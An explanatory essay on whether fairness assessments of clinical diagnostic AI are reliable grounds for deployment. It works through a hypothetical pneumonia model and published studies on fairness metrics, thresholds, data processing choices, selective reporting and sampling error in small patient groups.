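# How Reliable Are Fairness Assessments as Grounds for Deploying AI in Clinical Diagnosis?

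## What a fairness assessment measures and what it is used to decide

A diagnostic model is a computer program that uses patient data, such as an X-ray or blood test results, to estimate how likely the patient is to have a particular disease. Developers build most of these models by machine learning, fitting the program to many past cases with known diagnoses. A model built this way can do well on average but badly for some groups of patients. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained models to read chest X-rays and found gaps as large as 30% between age groups in how often the models left ill patients undiagnosed.

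A fairness assessment compares a model's behavior between groups of people, such as women and men or Black and white patients, and reports whether the differences are acceptable. The usual method, which researchers call disaggregated evaluation, is to measure performance in each group separately and treat a difference as evidence of unfairness. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) describes this method as common practice in healthcare and mostly discusses how it can mislead.

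### One model, from test set to approval

A hypothetical model reads chest X-rays in an emergency department and estimates the probability of pneumonia. Its developer tests it on 1,000 women and 1,000 men whose images were not used to build it. For each patient, the developer treats the majority opinion of three radiologists as the true diagnosis, which is called the reference standard. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, defines a reference standard in its 2025 draft guidance as the "best available representative truth", a definition that allows for it to be wrong.

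The model scores every image. Real models can return any value between 0 and 1, but this one returns only 0.05, 0.25 or 0.60 to keep the arithmetic easy to check. The developer sets the decision threshold at 0.25, so a score of 0.25 or higher counts as positive and sends the patient for a CT scan. Choosing this threshold involves a medical judgment. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain how to interpret such thresholds in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. A threshold of 25% means accepting up to three unnecessary scans for each pneumonia found. Their example is a model for ovarian tumors with an often recommended threshold of 10%, which means accepting advanced surgery on up to nine benign tumors for each malignant one.

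Splitting the results by sex gives four counts per group.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, flagged (true positives, TP) | 83 | 170 |
| Pneumonia, not flagged (false negatives, FN) | 17 | 30 |
| No pneumonia, flagged (false positives, FP) | 237 | 230 |
| No pneumonia, not flagged (true negatives, TN) | 663 | 570 |

Pneumonia is twice as common among the men (200 cases) as among the women (100). Among patients with pneumonia, the model flags 83% of the women and 85% of the men. Among patients without it, the model flags about 26% of the women and 29% of the men. Before the test, the developer wrote down the largest gap it would accept, a tolerance margin of five percentage points. Both gaps are smaller, so the model passes. Some procedures allow a third outcome. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) attaches a confidence interval to each measure and returns pass, fail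 or inconclusive.

A developer uses a passing fairness assessment to decide that a model is ready to sell. A regulator reads the developer's account of the assessment in the application for approval, and a hospital that buys the model relies partly on that approval. The doctor who sees the model's flag next to a patient's name has probably never seen the assessment results. They would be of limited use to the doctor anyway, because they compare group averages. All 35 studies in the systematic review *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* judged their bias corrections by group measures, and none measured whether similar individuals get similar results.

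People who deploy or use an AI system cannot assume that its developer ran a formal fairness test. In the interviews reported in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), some teams computed formal fairness measures, others inferred fairness from overall accuracy, and a few had no measure at all. Overall accuracy can completely hide a difference in performance between groups.

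### The measures, with their values

Four measures come straight from the counts.

| Measure | Formula | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 83/100 = 83% | 170/200 = 85% | 2 points |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 237/900 = 26.33% | 230/800 = 28.75% | 2.42 points |
| Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | 83/320 = 25.9% | 170/400 = 42.5% | 16.6 points |
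| Share flagged | (TP + FP) / all patients | 320/1,000 = 32% | 400/1,000 = 40% | 8 points |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags, and the false positive rate is the share of people without it whom the model flags. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease. In this test, 42.5% of flagged men have pneumonia, compared with about 26% of flagged women.

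Two further measures need the scores themselves.

| Score | Women with that score who have pneumonia | Men with that score who have pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 56 of 140 (40%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| 0.25 | 27 of 180 (15%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| 0.05 | 17 of 680 (2.5%) | 30 of 600 (5%) |

Calibration means that predicted risk matches the observed frequency of disease: P(disease | score = s) = s for every score s. The model is perfectly calibrated for the men but overstates the women's risk at every score. A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the absolute difference between predicted risk and observed frequency, weighting each score by the share of patients who received it. This error is 0.14 × 0.20 + 0.18 × 0.10 + 0.68 × 0.025 = 0.063 for the women and zero for the men.

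AUROC is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, with ties counting as half. The 100 ill and 900 other women form 90,000 such pairs, and the ill woman scores higher in 73,650 of them, for an AUROC of 0.818. For the men it is 132,000 out of 160,000 pairs, or 0.825. The two values are nearly equal, even though the scores are right for one sex and wrong for the other, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability from their ovarian model by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, but no patient would reach the threshold for advanced surgery.

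A fairness criterion turns a measure into a condition. Three of them account for much of the literature.

Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group: P(flagged | woman) = P(flagged | man). Here the values are 32% and 40%, so the model fails if the allowed margin is five points. This is an odd requirement for diagnosis, because a perfect model would flag exactly the patients with pneumonia, 10% of the women and 20% of the men, and so fail by a wider gap of ten points. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) made this objection in general form in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* and proposed equalized odds instead.

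The invented developer used equalized odds, which requires sensitivity and the false positive rate each to be equal across groups: P(flagged | ill, woman) = P(flagged | ill, man), and likewise for patients who are not ill. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, score a violation by the larger of the two gaps, which here is 2.42 points.

Equal calibration requires that women and men with the same score be equally likely to be ill: P(ill | score = s, woman) = P(ill | score = s, man) for every s. Among patients with a score of 0.60, 40% of the women and 60% of the men have pneumonia, so the model fails by 20 percentage points. A model can meet this condition with inaccurate scores, for example by overstating everyone's risk by the same amount.

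So the same scores for the same 2,000 people pass one criterion and fail two. When a disease is more common in one group, an imperfect model generally cannot meet both equalized odds and equal calibration. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) concludes that satisfying one measure cannot certify a system as fair without qualification. The failure that the developer's criterion missed also leads to unnecessary scans. Among people who score exactly 0.25, the model produces three false alarms per true case for men (150 to 50), which is the rate the threshold was meant to accept, but nearly six for women (153 to 27).

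### Reliability and validity

People who ask whether they can trust a fairness assessment may be concerned about its reliability or its validity. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) distinguishes the two using questions from political science: "can it be repeated?" for reliability and "is it right?" for validity.

A fairness assessment is reliable if repeating it would give the same verdict. The least demanding check of this is to rerun the same model on another computer, with the same patient records and threshold. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, tested this on four public datasets, one of them about hospital readmission. When only the arithmetic changed and the stored model stayed identical to the last bit, none of the verdicts reversed under the tests they had specified in advance. Switching to the compressed number formats that companies use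 to run models cheaply did reverse some. In the clearest case, a language model with 24 billion parameters, classifying people by employment status, failed a comparison by sex at full precision but passed it in an 8-bit format. The gap in the share of people selected fell from 0.0567 to 0.0417, against a tolerance of 0.05, and the larger equalized-odds gap fell from 0.0515 to 0.0394.

For every verdict that changed, the sampling uncertainty already spanned the line between pass and fail, so a different sample of people might also have reversed it. Zhang and Chu do not conclude that the 8-bit version is fairer, and their results don't support that conclusion. The sensible reading is that a pass just inside the margin is fragile, and that a report that omits the computing setup doesn't fully describe what the auditor tested.

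The word "reliable" is often used both for a model whose output is stable and for an assessment that can be trusted, but these are different properties. Using 99,492 records of patients with diabetes, Bellibatlu and colleagues found that a model's output hardly changed when they encoded equivalent information differently. They call this property reliability, and the model passed their test for it by three orders of magnitude. On the same data, the AUROC gap between subgroups was 0.262, which is very large.

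A fairness assessment is valid if its verdict concerns the harm that matters to patients. Yang and colleagues carefully chose to compare the errors that delay treatment. For models that detect a disease, they compared the rate of missed cases. For a model that labels an X-ray "No Finding", they compared false positives, because a false positive there is an ill patient labelled healthy. Roy and colleagues reason the same way about sepsis, where each hour of delay leads to more deaths. They give priority to the missed-case rate at a fixed rate of alarms.

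An assessment can be highly reliable and still invalid. The best-known case is a type of model that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The programs were for the people with the greatest health needs, but the models predicted future healthcare costs as a stand-in for need. Suppose an auditor checks one of these models for equal calibration by race and finds that Black and white patients with the same score went on to have the same healthcare costs. Two more auditors get the same result with new patients. Bellibatlu and colleagues note that the model in this case was calibrated within each group.

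Predicting cost instead of need also gave scores that were too low to the patients with the most unmet need. Jacobs and Wallach, drawing on an analysis by Obermeyer and colleagues, explain that Black and white patients with similar needs had very different costs because they had different access to care. Black and white patients with the same predicted cost were therefore not equally healthy, and only 18% of the patients whom one such model picked out were Black. More data would have made each audit more precise about cost without making it a better measure of need. Jacobs and Wallach add that validity comes in degrees and has to be supported by argument, which makes it hard to record as a simple pass.

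### From "the test found no gap" to "no harmful gap will occur"

Everyone who relies on the verdict infers that, because the test found no gap beyond the margin, the model will not harm one group more than another in use. That inference can be wrong even when the test result is correct, because the result is based on 2,000 past patients, one threshold and three radiologists' opinions, while the model will be used on future patients.

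Roy and colleagues point out that a clean result can mean that there is no disparity, that the diagnostic examined the wrong features, or that the group was too small for the test to detect anything, and the output looks the same in all three cases. They built artificial patient data with known faults to see when their own tools would fail. One tool, meant to identify the source of a disparity, classified all 144 controlled cases correctly. When they gave it the wrong list of suspect variables, it identified the source in none of 48 cases, and nothing in the output indicated a problem. Artificial data cannot show how often this happens in hospitals.

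Some of the uncertainty would remain even if the test included unlimited patients. Hardt and colleagues constructed two situations. In one, the best available score draws directly on a person's group, or on a close substitute such as the language spoken at home. In the other, the best score uses only a feature like income, which predicts the outcome itself and happens to differ between groups. Most people would judge these two scores differently, yet the joint distribution of outcome, group and score is identical in both situations. Any test computed from those three columns, which are the only ones in the pneumonia tables, therefore gives the same result for both.

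A failed fairness test also does not establish that the model is at fault. Pfohl and colleagues show that even the most accurate model possible will often perform unequally across groups when the disease is more common or more severe in some groups than in others.

Getting from the premise to the conclusion takes several further conditions, and each can break separately:

- The measure, at the threshold and with the data processing that the hospital will use, has to capture the error that hurts patients.
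- Each group has to include enough people with the disease for a gap of a worrying size to show up; the women's sensitivity above rests on 100 patients.
- The reference standard has to be equally accurate in each group, and the records have to assign patients to the right groups.
- The comparison has to separate what the model does from differences between the patients who happened to be in the test, such as age or severity of illness.
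- The hospital's patients, equipment and records have to resemble those in the test, since Yang and colleagues found that fairness on the original data did not consistently carry over to new sites.
- The model has to give the same answer when it receives the same case again, which is a live problem for language models.
- Doctors have to act on a flag in the same way whoever the patient is; if a flag led to a scan for men and a longer wait for women, every number in the tables would stay the same.

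## How the choice of metric, threshold and data processing changes the verdict

Assessing whether a model is fair requires choosing a measure, a decision threshold, the groups to compare and a way of preparing the records, and usually several options are defensible. The pneumonia model's verdict depended on the measure, since the model passed one criterion and failed two others on the same 2,000 patients. Changing the threshold, the groups or the data preparation can also reverse a verdict.

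### Equal ranking, unequal errors

Suppose a model's scores are normally distributed (they follow a bell curve) among healthy patients and among ill patients, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case. In group A, healthy patients score 0 on average and ill patients score 2. In group B, the averages are 0.4 and 2.4, so group B's scores are group A's shifted up by 0.4.

The shift does not affect AUROC, which compares ill and healthy patients within each group. AUROC is Φ(2/√2) = 0.92 in both groups, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, so an assessor who compares AUROC finds no gap.

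But a hospital has to apply a threshold. At a threshold of 1.0, the false positive rate is 1 − Φ(1.0) = 16% in group A and 1 − Φ(0.6) = 27% in group B. The gap between the groups is very different at other thresholds.

| Threshold | False positive rate, A and B | Gap | Sensitivity, A and B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% and 65.5% | 15.5 points | 97.7% and 99.2% | 1.5 points |
| 1.0 | 15.9% and 27.4% | 11.6 points | 84.1% and 91.9% | 7.8 points |
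| 2.5 | 0.6% and 1.8% | 1.2 points | 30.9% and 46.0% | 15.2 points |
| 4.5 | 0.0% and 0.0% | 0.0 points | 0.6% and 1.8% | 1.2 points |

With a tolerance margin of five points, the model passes on sensitivity but fails on false positives at a threshold of 0. At a threshold of 2.5, it fails on sensitivity but passes on false positives. At 4.5, it passes on both because it flags almost nobody, and it misses more than 98% of the ill patients.

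*Beyond Demographic Balance* (Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in real hospital records. It predicted deaths in intensive care using MIMIC-IV, a database from a Boston hospital, and compared several ways of making the model fairer. Reweighting, which gives some patients' records more influence in training, brought the false positive rate close to zero in every group. It also cut median sensitivity to between 15% and 45%, depending on the ethnic group, compared with roughly 70% to 96% for the other versions. Accuracy and AUROC still looked good. An assessor who compared only false positive rates would have preferred the version that missed most deaths.

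### Race gaps in 117 chest X-ray models

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of whether medical models behave like the shifted example, in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*. They built 133 models and used 702,206 images from ten public datasets of chest X-rays, skin lesions and retinas. Each model combined one of 13 public image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, with a simple classifier for one finding, such as a collapsed lung. They set one threshold per model for all patients, chosen to catch 80% of the positive images in a validation set.

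Sampling error almost always produces some gap between the best and worst group, even for a fair model. In one study, researchers redrew the test patients 1,000 times to estimate how large a gap chance alone would produce, then corrected for the number of models tested. Two of the hospitals with chest X-ray data, one in Boston and one at Stanford, had recorded patients' race.

| Race gaps in 117 chest X-ray models | Boston | Stanford |
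|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant gap in AUROC | 0 | 0 |
| Models with a significant gap in sensitivity | 0 | 0 |
| Models with a significant gap in false positive rate | 107 | 54 |
| Median gap in AUROC (expected by chance) | 0.060 (0.046) | 0.034 (0.033) |
| Median gap in false positive rate (expected by chance) | 11.8 points (3.8) | 5.9 points (2.9) |

An assessor comparing AUROC would have passed all 117 models at both hospitals, but one comparing false positive rates would have failed most of them in Boston. Groups with fewer false positives also tended to have more missed findings, as expected if scores were shifted between groups. Among Boston patients under 40, the models wrongly flagged a median of 13% of X-rays from Hispanic or Latino patients and 28% from White patients. The lower rate was not an advantage for Hispanic or Latino patients, because the models caught the finding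 in only 50% of their X-rays that showed it, compared with 70% for White patients.

Changing how the encoder was trained did not reduce the race gap in false positive rate. Lotfinia and colleagues tested another 299 models, most of them built on encoders they had trained themselves, some with equal numbers of images from each racial group. None of the 299 had a significant race gap in AUROC at either hospital, but 259 had a significant gap in false positive rate in Boston and 140 had one at Stanford. The median gap in false positive rate was 9.6 percentage points with racially balanced training and 9.3 with an untrained encoder. The researchers suggest that developers examine the threshold for each group before retraining a model, though they did not test whether changing the threshold removes the gap safely.

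For age, however, 64 of the 117 models had a significant gap in AUROC within hospitals. These models were worse at telling ill from healthy patients in some age groups than in others, and moving a threshold can't fix that.

Pooling hospitals and counting images rather than patients also changed the results. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled patients from all hospitals, 40 models had a significant race gap in AUROC, although none did within either hospital. All the Hispanic or Latino test patients came from Boston and most of the Asian ones from Stanford, so a gap between races in the pooled data may really be a gap between hospitals. Many patients also had several X-rays, which tend to resemble each other. After the race labels were shuffled so that only chance differences remained, a test that treated every image as independent still found a gap in false positive rate 52% of the time.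 Resampling whole patients reduced this to 5%, the rate expected from a sound test.

They also looked for the same pattern in 22 previously published studies, nine of which gave enough numbers to check. Among 34 gaps in AUROC between patient groups, at most one was significant, compared with 36 of 49 gaps in sensitivity or false positive rate. These include a much-cited underdiagnosis gap whose cause researchers dispute. One of the nine studies had also tested dermatologists, whose results likewise showed significant gaps in error rates but none in AUROC.

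The finding about false positives is strong, but I-don't-see-a-gap results for AUROC are much weaker evidence.

In Boston, an AUROC gap had to reach about 0.082 to count as significant for a typical model. When Lotfinia and colleagues degraded one group's scores, their test detected a gap of 0.042 only a quarter of the time and a gap of 0.078 about 64% of the time. A pure shift in scores should also produce a gap in sensitivity, but they found no significant one by race. AUROC and sensitivity both depend on the X-rays that show the finding, which are usually a minority, so the test was probably too weak to find moderate gaps in either. They acknowledge that a non-significant difference does not show equal performance. The race results also come from only two US hospitals and are based on simple classifiers on fixed encoders, with a threshold that no clinician chose.

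### Why the criteria conflict

Some disagreements between fairness measures would remain even with unlimited data. Suppose a model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in each of two groups, and so satisfies equalized odds exactly. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the model does not flag. Suppose also that 10% of one group and 30% of the other have the disease, and that the model is used on 1,000 people from each.

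In the group with 10% prevalence, the model flags 90 of the 100 ill people and 90 of the 900 healthy ones, so 90 of the 180 people it flags are ill, a positive predictive value of 50%. In the group with 30% prevalence, it flags 270 of the 300 ill people and 70 of the 700 healthy ones, which gives a positive predictive value of 270/340, or 79%.

The general relationship, with p for prevalence and PPV for positive predictive value, is:

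false positive rate = sensitivity × p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

If two groups have the same sensitivity and PPV but different prevalence, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model produces no false positives. To lower the PPV of the group with 30% prevalence to 50% without changing its sensitivity, the developer would have to raise its false positive rate from 10% to 39%, which would harm that group without helping anyone. To raise the PPV of the group with 10% prevalence to 79%, the developer would have to cut its false positive rate to 2.6%, which would require a much better model.

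The same conflict affects the most obvious remedy for the shifted scores, a separate threshold for each group. Raising group B's threshold from 1.0 to 1.4 makes both error rates equal to group A's. Whether this is fair depends on how common the disease is:

- If 10% of each group is ill, a score of 1.0 means a 10% risk in group A but only about a 5% risk in group B. The model overstates group B's risk, and the higher threshold corrects for it.
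- If 10% of group A and about 20% of group B are ill, a score of 1.0 means a 10% risk in both groups. The scores are already comparable, and with separate thresholds the hospital would scan people in group A at a 10% risk but make people in group B wait until theirs reached 20%.

AUROC, sensitivity and the false positive rate are identical in these two cases, so an assessor who looks only at those measures cannot tell whether the remedy would remove an injustice or create one. In a large comparison of models that predict patient outcomes, Pfohl (2020) found that forcing equality by penalizing group differences during training made the models less accurate and introduced calibration errors between groups.

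### Choosing a measure by the cost of each error

Because the criteria conflict, Neher and Wolfson (2026) argue in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* that the choice of measure depends on the clinical use and the kind of disparity at issue. The most direct way to choose is to ask what each error does to a patient. If a missed case is far worse than a false alarm, as with sepsis, sensitivity should come first. If a flag leads to risky surgery, false positives and positive predictive value matter more.

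People who agree on a model's test results can still disagree about which group it harms more, because they weigh missed cases and false alarms differently. In the shifted example, suppose that 10% of each group is ill and the threshold is 1.0. Per 1,000 patients, group A has about 16 missed cases and 143 false alarms, and group B has 8 missed cases and 247 false alarms. If a missed case does as much harm as 5 false alarms, the total harm is equivalent to 222 false alarms in group A and 287 in group B, so group B is worse off. If a missed case is as bad as 50 false alarms, the totals are 936 and 651, and group A is worse off. The totals are equal when a missed case is as bad as about 13 false alarms.

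*A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* applies this reasoning to two versions of UTICalc, a calculator for the risk of urinary tract infection, only one of which uses race. The versions differed significantly in equal opportunity, which requires equal sensitivity across groups, but performed similarly when compared on expected benefit to patients in each group. That result relies on a simplified model of what doctors do and on assumed values for each outcome. The need to assume values is a weakness of any assessment that weighs harms, because someone has to put a number on a missed infection. Choosing a measure without discussing harms still involves that judgment but leaves it unstated.

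Fairness measures that seem to contradict each other can reasonably be defended on the grounds that they answer different questions. A person who is ill wants to know how likely the model is to catch the illness, which is sensitivity. A doctor looking at a flag wants to know how likely the patient is to be ill, which is positive predictive value. Both answers can be correct even if they favor different groups. On this view, it is a mistake to call a model fair based on only one of them.

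I find no good reason to treat disagreement itself as a defect.

ing The evidence that tries to measure it as one is also weak.

In *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, Alsayed (2026) built an index of disagreement between measures and reported high values for a face recognition model. The study grouped people by the first letter of their names, so it has no bearing on real demographic gaps. In its results table, accuracy, false positives and false negatives all rank the four groups in the same order from best to worst. Computed from that table as defined, the index is about 0.9, but it falls to about 0.02 if accuracy is first converted to an error rate, so that lower is better for all three measures. Most of the reported disagreement may therefore come from comparing a measure where higher is better with measures where lower is better.

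### Groups, exclusions and data processing

After choosing a measure, an assessor still has to decide which groups to compare. In the study of intensive care deaths by Al Noman and colleagues, the model's sensitivity was 81% for Black patients overall, 94% for Black women with Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older Americans, and 40% for Black women in the "other" insurance category. The 40% figure rests on only five deaths, so it could easily be far off. But they also found differences in larger subgroups. The false positive rate for patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "other" was 28% overall, but it ranged from 21% to 37% across four subgroups with at least 24 deaths each.

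Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, measured how far such choices can move a result when the model stays the same. Their models predicted who has public health insurance, using US census data. They evaluated each model in 28 ways, combining three decisions:

- whether to compare White people with everyone else, or to compare all racial groups and take the largest gap between any two
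- whether to leave small groups out of the test
- whether to test on everyone or on one of six subsets, such as Los Angeles residents or US citizens

The fairness score was the larger of the two equalized-odds gaps, which runs from 0 (no gap) to 1. For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest of the 28 scores were at least 0.9 apart. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 under the standard evaluation and 0 under another. These extremes probably overstate the problem for a careful assessor, because the smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data, and a gap measured on a handful of people can easily be close to 1. Still, small groups are often merged into one, which can hide poor treatment of any of them.

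Researchers routinely discard or merge racial groups when they process data. In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) reviewed 142 publications. Among those that used COMPAS, a dataset about predicting reoffending, 59 explained how they had handled race. Only one kept all six racial categories, while 38 discarded some groups and 20 merged them. None of those 58 kept either Asian or Native American people as a separate group.

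The same review tested how such choices affect comparisons between models. Nine publications had used a dataset about a Portuguese bank's marketing calls, prepared in seven different ways. Simson, Fabris and Kern trained 13 models on each version and ranked them by performance and by fairness. The performance rankings were similar across versions, with an average rank correlation of 0.747, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The average for the fairness rankings was 0.04, so a developer who picked the fairest model under one version would have learned almost nothing about which was fairest under another.

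Part of that result is unsurprising, because some versions compared people by age and others by job or marital status, and a model that is fair by age need not be fair by marital status. The test also used a single dataset unrelated to medicine. A newer and much larger experiment had a similar result, although it varied the datasets instead of the processing. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) trained 5,440 models on 44 datasets to compare seven methods for reducing bias. The ranking of the methods changed considerably from case to case, and none was consistently best.

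Weighting the records can change the verdict. In Zhang and Chu's employment test, the full-precision language model narrowly failed equalized odds without weights but passed when they applied the survey's weights, which make the sample represent the population.

### Random seeds

A number called the seed fixes the random choices made in training, such as the order of the training cases. Changing only the seed can change how a model treats different groups while its overall performance stays the same. Amir, van de Meent and Wallace (2021) found this in models trained on hospital records, in *On the Impact of Random Seeds on the Fairness of Clinical Classifiers*. Outside medicine, *Your fairness may vary* (2021) tested models that detect toxic text. Across seeds, one model's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy on toxic and non-toxic text) stayed between 0.79 and 0.80, but its equalized-odds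 gap ranged from 0.11 to 0.30.

Fixing the random seed does not remove all variation between training runs, because software can carry out the same calculation in a different order each time. *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?* reports up to 12.6% variance in fairness between runs with identical settings and seeds.

The effect is not always large. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) examined many similarly accurate models that predict reoffending. The gaps between groups were similar across models, and two models picked at random gave the same prediction for 91% of people.

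If a hospital buys one particular model, the test measures that model's gap, and the gaps other seeds would have produced are irrelevant to the assessment. Seed effects matter when a developer retrains the model but relies on the old assessment, claims that a training method is fair after running it once, or trains many versions and submits the one that looks fairest.

### Selective reporting and preregistration

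A developer can try several metrics, thresholds and ways of processing the data, then report a combination under which the model passes. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes two ways to do this: reporting only the favorable measures, and adding or removing attributes, such as race or age, used to group patients for comparison. The name comes from p-hacking, in which scientists rerun an analysis until a result becomes statistically significant.

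The more evaluations a developer runs, the more likely a biased model is to pass at least one. If each evaluation has a 20% chance of wrongly passing a biased model, five independent evaluations have a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance of producing at least one pass. Real evaluations share the same patients, so the chance is usually lower, but it still grows with every attempt. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) describe how this can happen without bad intentions. A developer who searches many models for the least discriminatory one may choose a model that looks fair only by luck in the test data, and its apparent fairness then disappears in use.

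One defense is to run every reasonable combination of choices and report all the results, an approach called multiverse analysis. If a model passes in nearly all of them, the verdict does not depend on a lucky choice. If it passes in only a few, readers can see which decisions produced the pass. The analysis need not require a prohibitive amount of computation. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern varied how their models were built, which gave 61,440 combinations, and a random 1% of them was enough to identify the most influential decisions.

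A multiverse analysis depends on someone deciding which choices are reasonable, and a long list of poor choices can hide the one that matters. It also doesn't make sense to average over metrics that measure different things. If missed cases are what harms patients, passing on ten other metrics doesn't make up for failing on sensitivity. According to *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026), researchers haven't agreed on how to present the results, and most just show the spread in a chart.

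Preregistration deals with the problem earlier, by having the assessor write down the choices before seeing any of the model's scores on the test data. The assessor files this plan somewhere that records the date and prevents later changes. For a diagnostic model, the plan would include the main measure and the reason for it, the threshold, the groups, the rules for excluding or merging patients, the processing steps and the tolerance margin. The assessor can still run other analyses, but has to label them as unplanned. Zhang and Chu propose such a protocol for fairness audits, which also covers the computing setup, and they labeled each of their own analyses as planned or unplanned.

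The developer of the pneumonia model did only part of this. It fixed its margin before the test, but it could still choose equalized odds after learning that the model would fail the other two criteria.

Preregistration cannot fix a bad measure, and a developer who has already explored the test data can register a plan they know will succeed. An assessor can prevent this by testing the model on data the developer has never seen. The hospital also has to use the model as registered, because changing the threshold can change the gap between groups. In the shifted example, the gap in false positive rate is 1.2 points at the tested threshold of 2.5, but 11.6 points if the hospital lowers the threshold to 1.0 to catch more cases.

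## Sampling error in small patient groups

An assessor who fixes every choice in advance can still reach the wrong verdict by chance, because a test covers only a sample of patients. The pneumonia model passed with a sensitivity gap of 2 points, against a margin of 5, but the test included only 100 ill women and 200 ill men. The 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true gaps compatible with the data, runs from 7 points in the women's favor to 11 points in the men's. A model that caught 85% of ill patients of both sexes would fail about a quarter of tests this size, and one that caught 85% of ill men but only 75% of ill women would pass about one in six.

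The 1,700 healthy patients in the test don't narrow that range, because sensitivity depends only on people who have the disease. The number of ill patients in the smallest group limits the precision, and that number can be low even when the test set is large. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, used 22,281 chest X-rays to test a model that detects an enlarged heart. For Black patients (1,164 X-rays), the margin of error was 2 points for accuracy but 6 points for sensitivity. For morbidly obese patients (711 X-rays), it was 3 points for accuracy and 8 for sensitivity.

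### How small a gap a test can find

Suppose each of two independent groups has n ill patients, and the model detects the illness in each patient with probability p. The observed sensitivity in each group has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The variances add, so the difference in observed sensitivity between the groups has a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/n).

A test at the 5% significance level reports a gap if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens 5% of the time when there is no gap. A true gap of exactly 1.96 standard errors would be found only half the time, because the observed gap is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. To find the gap in 80% of tests, which statisticians call 80% power, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. This gives the minimum detectable difference, the smallest true gap that a test of a given size would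 usually find:

minimum detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

For a sensitivity of 85%, this is 2.80 × √(0.255/n).

| Ill patients per group | Minimum detectable difference | All patients per group, if 5% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 points | 1,000 |
| 100 | 14 points | 2,000 |
| 200 | 10 points | 4,000 |
| 800 | 5 points | 16,000 |
| 3,200 | 2.5 points | 64,000 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many patients. The figures are slightly optimistic, because the formula uses the variance at 85% sensitivity for both groups. If the worse group's sensitivity is 80%, detecting the 5-point gap takes about 900 ill patients per group. With 50 per group, the smallest detectable gap is closer to 24 points.

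When the groups differ in size, 2/n becomes 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, and the smaller group contributes most of the sum. With 50 ill patients in one group and an unlimited number in the other, the minimum detectable difference is still 14 points. Adding thousands of patients from the majority group therefore does very little to reduce it.

A study often finds "no significant difference in sensitivity" because its sample is too small to detect one. With 50 ill patients per group, a model that misses 15% of the ill patients in one group and 25% in the other will usually produce that result. False positive rates are much easier to compare because most patients are healthy. The 16,000 patients per group needed to detect a 5-point gap in sensitivity would be enough to detect a gap of about 1.4 points in a false positive rate of 25%.

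### Gaps that appear by chance

Small samples also create apparent gaps between groups. Many assessments report the difference between the best and worst group. This difference cannot be negative, so when the true rates are equal, random variation can only raise it above zero. Suppose a model catches 85% of ill patients in every group, and each group includes 100 ill patients. Each observed sensitivity then has a standard error of 3.6 points, and the expected difference between the highest and lowest is 4 points with two groups, about 7 with four and 11 with ten. With four groups, the observed difference would exceed a five-point margin about three times in four, even though the model is equally sensitive in all of them.

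*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) found the same upward bias in every summary of group differences it examined, including those built into common fairness software. The bias also distorts comparisons between attributes, so a model can look less fair by language than by age merely because there are more languages, with fewer people in each.

Their correction uses the variance between groups, because its bias has a simple formula:

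corrected variance = observed variance between groups − average squared standard error

The corrected variance is the observed variance minus the variance expected from sampling error, or zero if the difference is negative. Suppose four groups of 100 ill patients have sensitivities of 81%, 84%, 86% and 88%. The observed variance is 8.9 squared percentage points, but sampling error alone would produce about 12.9, so the corrected variance is zero and the seven-point gap could easily be noise. If the sensitivities are instead 75%, 84%, 86% and 95%, the observed variance is 67 and sampling error accounts for only 12. That leaves a corrected variance of 55, which is a standard deviation of 7.4 points between groups.

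A corrected value of zero does not show that the groups are equal, and the method does not identify which group is worse off. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, also causes problems because each resample adds its own noise. In simulations with 100 equally well-served groups, the usual 95% bootstrap interval never contained the true value, even with the correction. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract roughly twice as much from each resample's estimate. With this change, the intervals contained the true value between 93% and 99.7% of the time across their scenarios. On census data about income, the uncorrected intervals indicated real differences in sensitivity by race and by age, but the doubly corrected intervals included zero for both.

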